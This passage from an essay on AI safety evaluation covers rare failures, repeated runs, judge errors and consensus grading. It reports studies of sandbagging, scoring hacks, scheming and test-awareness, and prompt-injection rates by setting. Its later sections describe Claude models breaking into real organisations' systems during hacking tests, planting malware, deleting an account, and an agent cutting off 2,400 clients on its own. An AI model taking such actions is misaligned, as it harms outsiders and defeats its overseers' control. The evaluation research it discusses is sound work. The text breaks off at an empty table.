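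The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 (54%). Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective, though, and when small changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the existing tests got 16. The simulation also failed a preregistered test against the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was more accurate on 8 of 11.

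Models also seldom mistake real conversations for tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is therefore less likely to distort the forecast.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and online services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, a third model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

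Deployment simulation still uses plain sampling, so it has the same trouble with rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate the method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one such failure on average, but there is a 37% chance it would contain none. Discovering a new kind of failure takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their automated audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. Allowing for chance, that covers only behaviours that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The researchers suggest using importance sampling in future, which would mean sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for their overrepresentation.

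### The choice of situations and the limits of the judge

Every failure probability depends on the set of situations it covers. The 0.05% deletion rate in the example comes from a test in which 1% of prompts can trigger a deletion. For a company whose requests can all trigger one, the rate is 5%.

Eshra and colleagues say that a different set of prompts defines a different probability of failure. They build prompts from strings of 40 tokens, using another language model's vocabulary, and changing which model supplied it shifted some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They therefore do not regard the shift as error, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. Even a small change of wording can change the estimate. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but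 for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

Deployment simulation addresses this objection most directly, but only for situations that resemble past use. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, developers' applications and conversations with attached files. A new model may also attract new uses or come with new tools, and old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on those uses or tools. Outsiders have to rely on older public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used one such collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

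A defender of the third position can reply that an average benchmark score depends just as much on the choice of prompts. Someone who states a probability at least has to say which event it refers to, and others can then recalculate it for a different mix of situations. This is a good reply if the evaluator has tested the relevant situations separately, but it doesn't help with a situation that no test covered.

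The other shared limit is that the judge can miss harmful behavior. In the experiment with the explosive, an answer counted as harmful if it named one of three acids, so a harmful answer that avoided those words would have counted as safe. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might cause harm that their judge would not detect. Some of OpenAI's graders check the model's written reasoning for deception, and would miss it if the model stopped writing down its intentions.

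More runs can't correct for this. If a judge recognizes only half of the deletions and makes no other mistakes, the estimate will settle at half the true rate, and the confidence interval around it will keep narrowing.

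## Is an inconsistent failure noise or a property of the model?

People who favour consistent tests and people who estimate each failure's probability disagree about whether an occasional failure is noise or a property of the model. Suppose an evaluation records a model complying with a harmful request in one of a hundred runs. If that result was a measurement error, such as a mistake by the judge, it doesn't help predict the next hundred runs, and evaluators are right to discount it. But the model may have a stable 1% chance of complying. The failure rate is then a property of the model, even though no one can predict which runs will fail, and an evaluator who discounts the failure loses information about that rate.

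Evaluators can test this by running the same prompts again. If failures are noise that can occur on any prompt, a prompt that failed the first time should be no more likely than the others to fail again. If each prompt has a stable failure probability, mostly the same prompts should fail both times.

### Five runs against 150

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) made this comparison on AIR-Bench, the 5,694-prompt safety benchmark that Spagliardi and colleagues cut to six items. They ran every prompt five times on each of two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and 150 times on each in a separate test. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, marked an answer as a failure if it was harmful or did not properly refuse a harmful request.

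| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-run test | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The failure rate hardly changed, while the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Stable probabilities would produce both results. If 100 prompts each fail on 1% of runs, five runs per prompt should produce about five failures in 500 runs, on about five different prompts. With 150 runs per prompt, the rate should still be about 1%, or 150 failures in 15,000 runs, but about 78 different prompts should fail at least once.

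Shallow testing estimated the average failure rate well, since 28,470 responses per model gave almost the same rate as 854,100. The deeper test is unnecessary for learning only how often a model fails on this mix of prompts. But a developer who wants to know which requests can get past the model's refusals would, after five runs, have missed about half of the prompts that failed in Qwen's deeper test and about three quarters of those that failed in Gemma's.

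The results also suggest that failures don't fall on prompts at random. Of the 771 prompts that failed in Qwen's five-run test, 764 (99%) failed at least once in the 150-run test, compared with 16% of the prompts that had passed. For Gemma, the figures were 76 out of 84 (90%) and 3.8%. If every prompt had Qwen's average failure rate of 7.5%, practically all 5,694 would have failed at least once in 150 runs, but only 27% did.

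However, most of this evidence concerns failures that are not very rare. Qwen's 771 prompts failed on nearly three of their five runs on average. The 790 hidden failures are more relevant, but the researchers didn't run those prompts a third time to see whether they failed again. Noise could in principle explain why there were 790. If each response to the 4,923 other prompts had the same chance, about one in 860, of being marked as failing because of a glitch in the model or a mistake by the judge, about 790 of those prompts would have been marked as failing at least once in 150 runs.

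### Finding hidden failures on a budget

If the hidden failures were noise of that kind, nothing about a prompt would help predict them. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict them from each prompt's wording and meaning, using XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The only test results they trained it on came from the five-run test. They scored each prompt with a version that had not been trained on any other prompt in the same group of related requests, so that it could not rely on near-copies. They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs and checked the ranking against the 150-run test.

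In the top tenth of Qwen's ranking, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) had a hidden failure, which is 2.54 times the base rate of 16.0%. In Gemma's top tenth, 40 of 561 prompts had one, which is 1.87 times Gemma's base rate. So hidden failures depend at least partly on what the prompt asks for. A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar known failures, did nearly as well, at 2.40 times the base rate for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma.

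Evaluators with a limited number of runs can use this ranking to choose which prompts to rerun. After running every prompt five times, running only the top tenth of Qwen's remaining prompts 150 times would take about 74,000 runs instead of 738,000. It would find 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Gemma it would find 18.7%. Most hidden failures would still be missed, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not show that a prompt is safe. The ranking also depends on failures that have already occurred, so it would probably be less useful for a kind of failure that no prompt has yet produced.

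They also tried the method on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, running each one 25 times. The top tenth contained one of two hidden failures when Qwen had a safety prompt and three of 21 when it did not. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

The judge is the weak point because it agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses. Such a judge could quite possibly raise a false alarm on one safe answer in 860, and its false alarms may also cluster on similar prompts. The predictions are therefore good evidence that the hidden failures are not spread at random, but weaker evidence that all of them were real.

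### Repeated runs at temperature zero

If occasional failures came only from the random choice of words, they would disappear at temperature zero. Broadwater (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using 90 AIR-Bench prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the same two small models. When the number of runs at temperature zero increased from three to 100, failures appeared in many more risk categories. Larsen had also found some variation at temperature zero in the refusal experiment.

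In a preliminary test on Gemma with other prompts, 5.5% of responses failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. These rates don't show how many failures were occasional, because a prompt that fails every time also adds to the average. Temperature zero also isn't always the safest setting. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature zero were incoherent text, which Broadwater counted as a failure along with harmful answers and unclear refusals.

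*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that some models changed places in the safety ranking after many runs. If so, developers who rely on only a few runs per prompt could choose the wrong model. The detailed figures are weaker evidence of this. With three runs per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B had a safety score of 0.989 and Gemma 0.978. With 100 runs, GPT-OSS-20B failed on 7.8% of responses and Gemma on 19.5%. The gap between them grew much wider, but their order stayed the same.

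The extra runs probably didn't cause the wider gap either. An average over three runs is less precise than one over 100, but it isn't systematically too favourable. The two figures use different scales, because the safety score gives half credit for an unclear refusal and the failure rate gives none. Even with half credit, Gemma's 100-run results would score about 0.88, too far below 0.978 for chance to be a likely explanation. Some other difference between the tests, perhaps in the grading, must account for the rest.

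The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding unclear refusals raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent text lowers it to 2.5.

The conference paper also describes the failure rate itself as rising with the number of runs. The much larger AIR-Bench test contradicts this, because its rates stayed almost the same while the number of failing prompts rose. These studies all share an author, a judge model and two of the tested models, so they don't independently confirm one another.

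### Failures on a few inputs

A low average failure rate can come from many inputs that each fail occasionally or from a few that fail nearly every time. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found examples of inputs that fail nearly every time in school maths problems. They turned each problem into a template and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions. In one version, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. There are 24 blue golf balls, but GPT-OSS-20B's answer was 12. The fraction 2/7 was involved in 82% of the model's failures on that template.

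The other two models had similar weak spots. When a recipe's ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water had a 1 for the water, Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason. That value accounted for 86% of its failures on the template. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a single number accounted for 81% of the failures on another template. These are the most striking cases. On a template where Gemini failed more often, about 2.6% of the time, its failures were spread much more evenly.

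Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several runs and counted a failure only if the vote was wrong. If a model gets a problem wrong on 10% of runs, a majority vote over 16 runs will almost never be wrong, so this method leaves most occasional failures out of the count. With fewer runs per vote, the failures were less concentrated. The maths results therefore suggest that models make some errors that are tied to particular inputs and others that are scattered by chance, but they don't show that rare safety failures are tied to particular inputs.

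The two kinds of error require different tests. If a failure occurs on one in a hundred runs of the same prompt, the evaluator needs to run that prompt more times. If it occurs every time the prompt contains 2/7, repeating a version with 3/7 will never reveal it, so the evaluator needs to test more versions of the prompt.

When failures are concentrated on certain inputs, rare failures can be measured with fewer runs. Kim and colleagues sampled more often from the inputs where models tended to fail, which reduced the number of runs they needed by a factor of 156 in the best case, though usually by much less. They could then distinguish models that all seemed nearly perfect. On one template, every model was more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and GPT-OSS-20B's was 0.025%.

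### Incoherent and systematic failures

Some researchers treat inconsistency as a clue to why a model fails. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that a very capable AI might be a "hot mess", acting in ways that serve no consistent goal, instead of single-mindedly pursuing the wrong one. He and four other researchers, two of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme, later tried to measure this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

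error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. The share of the error due to variance is the "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a pass-or-fail test, this has a simple form. Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and let p be the failure probability. The average result is p and the right result is 0, so bias² is p². The variance is p(1 − p). The two add up to p, which gives

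error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

A failure that occurs on one run in a hundred therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, whether the model lost track of its task or deliberately sabotaged it on that run. On a single pass-or-fail item, the measure contains no information beyond the failure probability. It is also close to the opposite of reliability. In the earlier example, rudeness had a single-run reliability of 0.89 and would have an error-incoherence of 0.10, while file deletion had a reliability of 0.05 and would have an error-incoherence of 0.95.

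Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about safety-related attitudes such as self-preservation, with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions explain some of this, but longer-than-usual attempts at the same question also had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, which would be a fact about the questions and not the models.

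Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest. Thirty runs gave stable averages over all the questions but not necessarily for each question, because further runs kept turning up rare answers. This matches what happened on AIR-Bench.

Hägele and colleagues summarize their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objects that a model with a tiny bias and a larger variance counts as highly incoherent but can still pursue a harmful goal. In the discussion below the post, Hägele and colleagues conceded that some of their wording had overstated the implications, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more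 precise name. They defended their main argument, saying that a model that schemed against its developers would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would show up as bias.

This is a good answer for a model that schemes on most runs, but a model that schemed on one run in a hundred would look incoherent under the formula. Another commenter pointed out that varying behaviour at random is the best strategy in many games, so an inconsistent model may still have a goal. Evaluators who want to know whether a rare failure was purposeful will have to read the transcripts.

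In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) worries about the opposite mistake. She argues that a model can gradually drift from the truth while its answers stay consistent with one another, and that consistency checks alone would not detect this drift. Kinne founded a company that has developed a method for detecting it, so she has an interest in the problem, but her point follows from the difference between reliability and validity.

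The finding about long tasks matters for reliability weighting whatever the cause of the failures. On pass-or-fail items, one minus the error-incoherence is the chance that a second run of an item will fail if the first run failed. If errors become more incoherent as tasks get longer, agents' failures on long tasks will be harder to reproduce, and a rule like OpenAI's 50% threshold would exclude more of them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance, but they consider this impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually can't undo their actions and try again.

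## Telling a rare failure from a grading mistake

Even when a model occasionally fails, most of the runs a judge flags may be safe, because there are so many more safe runs to misjudge. This is a serious objection to keeping every rare flag in the results.

Suppose a model fails on one run in 1,000 and an evaluator collects 100,000 runs. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs. It will flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 safe runs, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are right. In general,

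share of flags that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the failure rate, s is the share of failures the judge catches and f is the share of safe runs it wrongly flags. If the model failed on one run in ten, the same judge would be right in 91% of its flags.

Simply counting flags would put the failure rate at 1.09%, eleven times too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate. The simplest correction is

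true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

which gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001, as it should. But the result depends heavily on f. An evaluator who thought f was 0.9% would get a failure rate of 0.21%, twice the true figure, and one who thought it was 1.1% would get a rate below zero. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 runs that are known to be safe.

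Many judges have false-positive rates above 1%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that extra runs also create more chances for a mistake. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a prompt that the model always handles safely has a 78% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 runs.

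The objection is much weaker for failures that leave a record. If a program searches the logs for deleted files and wrongly flags only one safe run in 100,000, it will raise about one false flag alongside 90 correct ones. Failures that someone has to interpret, such as manipulation or careless medical advice, are harder to tell from grading mistakes.

### From flagged to confirmed

An audit of seven models against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, gives some idea of how many flagged failures are confirmed on review. The auditors divided the constitution into 205 testable requirements. They then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another in difficult simulated conversations, and a judge scored the transcripts. Claude models reviewed each flagged transcript, and borderline cases went to a second round of review.

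| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 9/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 36% | 9/10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 33% | 9/10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 45% | 10/10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 41% | 10/10 |
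| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 58% | 10/10 |

Reviewers confirmed a smaller share of flags for the models with fewer violations, as the formula predicts. But this is weak evidence. The counts are small, and an appendix to the audit gives different ones (5 flagged and 2 confirmed for Sonnet 4.6, 37 flagged and 27 confirmed for Sonnet 4). With the appendix's counts, the pattern across all seven models mostly disappears.

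The severity column matters more for the argument about weighting. Reviewers rejected 13 of Opus 4.6's 20 flags. In one they confirmed, the model was monitoring a company's infrastructure at night, mistook a routine data sync for an attack, and cut off 2,400 clients when staff hadn't replied after about three minutes. An evaluator who gave every Opus 4.6 flag a weight of 0.35 would have counted this as about a third of a failure.

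### Agreement when failures are rare

Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's. Broadwater and Broadwater did this for 200 answers and found 80% agreement and a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.598. The judge flagged 45% of the answers and the person flagged 48%, so they would have agreed on about half by chance, and kappa is roughly (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5). The person agreed with 81.1% of the judge's flags, and the judge caught 76.0% of the failures the person flagged.

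Nearly half of those 200 answers were failures, so the 81.1% is a poor guide to a test in which failures are rare. The judge wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 safe answers, or 16%. It can't have wrongly flagged safe answers that often in the full test, where it flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's answers. The sample must have contained a much larger share of difficult cases.

Raw agreement is almost meaningless when failures are rare. On StrongREJECT with a safety prompt, Broadwater and Broadwater's two grading methods agreed on 98.8% of answers, but kappa was only 0.387. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.29 for an automatic detector of agent behaviour, on a sample in which 75 of 81 human labels were negative. The judge in the worked example is correct on 99% of runs but has a kappa of 0.15, and a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9%.

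Kappa isn't a good weight either. If the model in the example failed on 10% of runs, the same judge with the same error rates would have a kappa of 0.89. Weighting by kappa would therefore give a failure less weight because it is rare, much as weighting by reliability does.

### Requiring two judges to agree

Suppose the evaluator adds a second judge with the same error rates and counts only the runs that both flag. If the judges' mistakes are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 failures (0.9²) and about 10 of the safe runs (0.01²). The share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 89%, and the evaluator misses only nine more failures than with one judge.

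A second judge helps less when it shares the first judge's blind spots. If the two judges' verdicts on safe runs have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both wrongly flag a safe run is f² + ρf(1 − f). Replacing f with s gives the chance that both catch a failure.

| Correlation | Failures both flag | Safe runs both flag | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 109 | 43% |
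| 0.3 | 84 | 307 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 86 | 603 | 13% |

Correlations of this size are realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in a safety dataset. The average correlation between their errors was 0.60, which makes three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the individual judges averaged 71%. Spotting a rare failure is a different task, so the correlation between judges' errors could be higher or lower. On a more general dataset, leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), so a weaker judge of a different kind may add more than another strong one.

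Unanimous agreement among graders is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time.

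A consensus rule can also remove real failures that only one judge recognizes. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents assessing a brain scan. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. A fourth agent, which combined their answers, acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but still sided with the majority.

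People disagree in the same way. For *DisaBench*, a test of harms to disabled people, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) collected 525 answers from three models and had two annotators with experience of disability label each one. The annotators agreed that 67 answers were harmful and disagreed about 143. A fifth rater then judged 57 of the disputed answers harmful. Counting only the answers that both annotators called harmful would have missed 57 of the 124 answers judged harmful, or 46%. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on one fifth rater, whose background was in red-teaming. These harms were not rare, but disputes were most common in two important categories, denial of human rights and advice that encourages people to hide a disability.

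The best practical evidence for consensus comes from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's judge models flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second model failed to corroborate 94% of them. The company chose new judge models for some kinds of failure, relaxed the grading instructions, and in most cases required several runs of the same judge to be unanimous. On a set of 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so the changes didn't reduce detection on these cases.

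The judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check. However, the team left borderline cases out of that set, and many of the new instructions tell the judge to pass anything that is a judgement call. The check therefore can't show what happened to subtle failures. If a judge recognizes a subtle failure on half of its readings, requiring three unanimous readings keeps one in eight such failures, and requiring five keeps one in 32.

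### Using disagreement to decide what to review

People who want to keep rare failures can accept the base-rate calculation and still reject down-weighting. Giving each of the 1,089 flags a weight of 0.08 produces roughly the right total, which is enough to estimate a failure rate, but it doesn't show which flags are real. Someone who reads the transcripts can often tell. This is feasible because the first judge cut 100,000 runs to 1,089, and failures are about 80 times as common among those as in the full set.

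A second judge can then help reviewers order the queue. In the example with independent judges, both flag 91 runs, of which 81 are failures. Exactly one judge flags another 1,996, of which only 18 are failures. At an assumed five minutes per transcript, the first group takes less than eight hours to review. The second takes 166 hours, or about nine hours per failure. Nine hours is too long to spend finding a rude reply but worth spending to find a deleted database, so severity should determine how far down the queue reviewers go. If they can't read every disputed transcript, they can read a random sample and estimate how many failures the rest contain.

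Spending five minutes on each of MagicSchool's 140,000 flags would have taken more than six years of full-time work. The company now records split verdicts as "minority reports" and keeps them out of the main queue. This preserves the evidence, but the failures in it will be found only if someone reads some of the reports.

AI reviewers are much cheaper than human ones. After Claude models had mistakenly gained access to the open internet in four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for similar incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a reviewer that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models' transcripts, as were the reviewers for most of the models in the constitution audit, so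 both stages could miss failures that fall in the models' shared blind spots.

Better models do make better judges. Sheahan (2026) found in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that GPT-5 detected misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations more accurately than o3, which did better than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to those of human experts. Problem cases were more common in the test set than in real traffic, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be wrong in real use.

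Reviewers should assess a transcript before they see the judge's verdict. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 transcripts, confirmed all of them in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement. Reviewers should also look for failures other than the one the judge was asked about. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined 25 apparent false positives from a test of factual errors and found that 22 were correct detections of a different error. According to *Section 4b*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a search for deliberate underperformance flagged 20 of 1,000 transcripts. Only one of the 20 showed possible underperformance, but in two others the model had hacked the scoring system.

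A failure that a reviewer has confirmed counts even if it never happens again, although further runs help show how often it occurs.

### What review can't settle

Some disagreements remain after careful reading. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes annotators who misunderstood the task from those who read an ambiguous rule differently and those who hold different values. Better training can reduce misunderstandings, and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, for example by specifying whether a ban on "offensive language" covers quotation for educational purposes. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people and found that disagreement depended systematically on factors such as the raters' education and experience of toxic behaviour.

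Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked the verdicts of three AI judges and could answer "can't tell". The person disagreed with one judge on three of ten transcripts, and the paper attributes this to the person misreading the grading instructions.

When a dispute can't be resolved, evaluators can report a range. In *DisaBench*, the share of harmful answers is 13% if only unanimous verdicts count and 40% if every disputed answer counts as harmful. The fifth rater's decisions put it at 24%. The wide range means that the result depends more on how people define harm than on how many answers they read.

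Reviewing flags also can't reveal failures that no judge flagged. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognize human rights violations, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Sending disagreements to a reviewer doesn't help when every judge makes the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a study of automated triage, therefore also flags cases that two models both label normal with high uncertainty. This catches shared mistakes only if the models' uncertainty is high in those cases.

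Random checks of unflagged runs are a poor way to find rare failures that the judge missed. In the worked example, the first judge misses ten failures among 98,911 unflagged runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. Evaluators can learn more by planting known failures, including subtle ones, among the transcripts and counting how many the judge catches.

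## Failures that are regular in one situation and absent elsewhere

Planting failures among the transcripts shows how well a judge recognizes them, but not how the model behaves in untested situations. A context-dependent failure is easy to reproduce once an evaluator has found the situation that triggers it. Until then, no number of reruns of the existing items will reveal it.

### More runs or more situations

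Suppose two failures each occur on 0.008% of runs on average. The first is a chance failure, equally likely on every prompt. The second is context-dependent, occurring on 80% of runs for one prompt in 10,000 and never for the rest. The table gives the chance that an evaluator sees each failure at least once.

| Test | Chance failure | Context-dependent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 7.7% | 7.7% |
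| 1,000 prompts, 100 runs each | 99.97% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 prompts, 1 run each | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Repeating the same 1,000 prompts makes the chance failure almost certain to appear, but it hardly helps find the context-dependent one, because nine times out of ten the set contains no prompt that triggers it. Using the same number of runs on new prompts finds both, but only if the prompts come from a pool that includes the triggering situation. For example, a hundred thousand requests for dangerous information will not show what an agent does when its task turns out to be impossible.

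Whether reliability weighting discounts such a failure depends on what the evaluator repeats. If the test includes the triggering prompts and the evaluator reruns them, the context-dependent failure has a single-run reliability of 0.8, by the formula used earlier for rudeness and file deletion. The chance failure has a reliability of zero, because no prompt is more prone to it than another. A rule based on repeated runs would therefore keep the context-dependent failure, but one based on agreement between items might drop it, because the triggering prompts give different results from all the others.

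### Prompt injection in four settings

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model released only to a small group of partners, shows how much a failure rate can depend on the setting. It includes four tests of prompt injection. The figures below are the success rates of attacks on models using extended reasoning. For the last three tests, the figures are for models without additional safeguards.

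| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, at least one success in 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Web browsing, share of attempts | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |

The attacks differ from test to test, so models can only be compared directly within a row. Mythos 5 had the best result Anthropic had seen on the Gray Swan benchmark and came close to Mythos Preview in coding and computer use, but in the browser, attacks on it succeeded five times as often as attacks on Mythos Preview. Anthropic noticed this because it tested browsing separately. It then developed new safeguards, and with these in place no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

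### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic had no such separate test for the situation that caused its most serious known failures of 2026. In September, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. The instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack. They told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

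Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it. One of these machines leaked login details, which the model used to get into the company's database. Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its practice target shut down, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. The model then broke into an outsider's machine.

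The victims could not be relied on for warnings either. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations affected by the first three incidents it disclosed and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

The four incidents involved seven runs because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. This repetition suggests that the situation mattered more than luck, but how strongly depends on how many other runs of the exercise ended harmlessly.

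How rare the failure looks depends on which transcripts Anthropic counts. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The scan found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500, but missed a batch of transcripts that contained the seventh. The wider search, which found no others as severe, covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The seven runs are about one in 69 million of those. Neither figure estimates how often these models would do the same if they again had an impossible task and an open internet connection.

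### The audit and the recreation

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on broad measures of safety and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It placed the model slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all earlier Claude models. In testing, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. Monitoring also found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic therefore knew of the general tendency, but it later wrote that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

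After the incidents, Anthropic used an AI auditor that simulates the model's surroundings to recreate the situation. In the first scenario, the model had to solve a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malware or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the model had ordinary technical work it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

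| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
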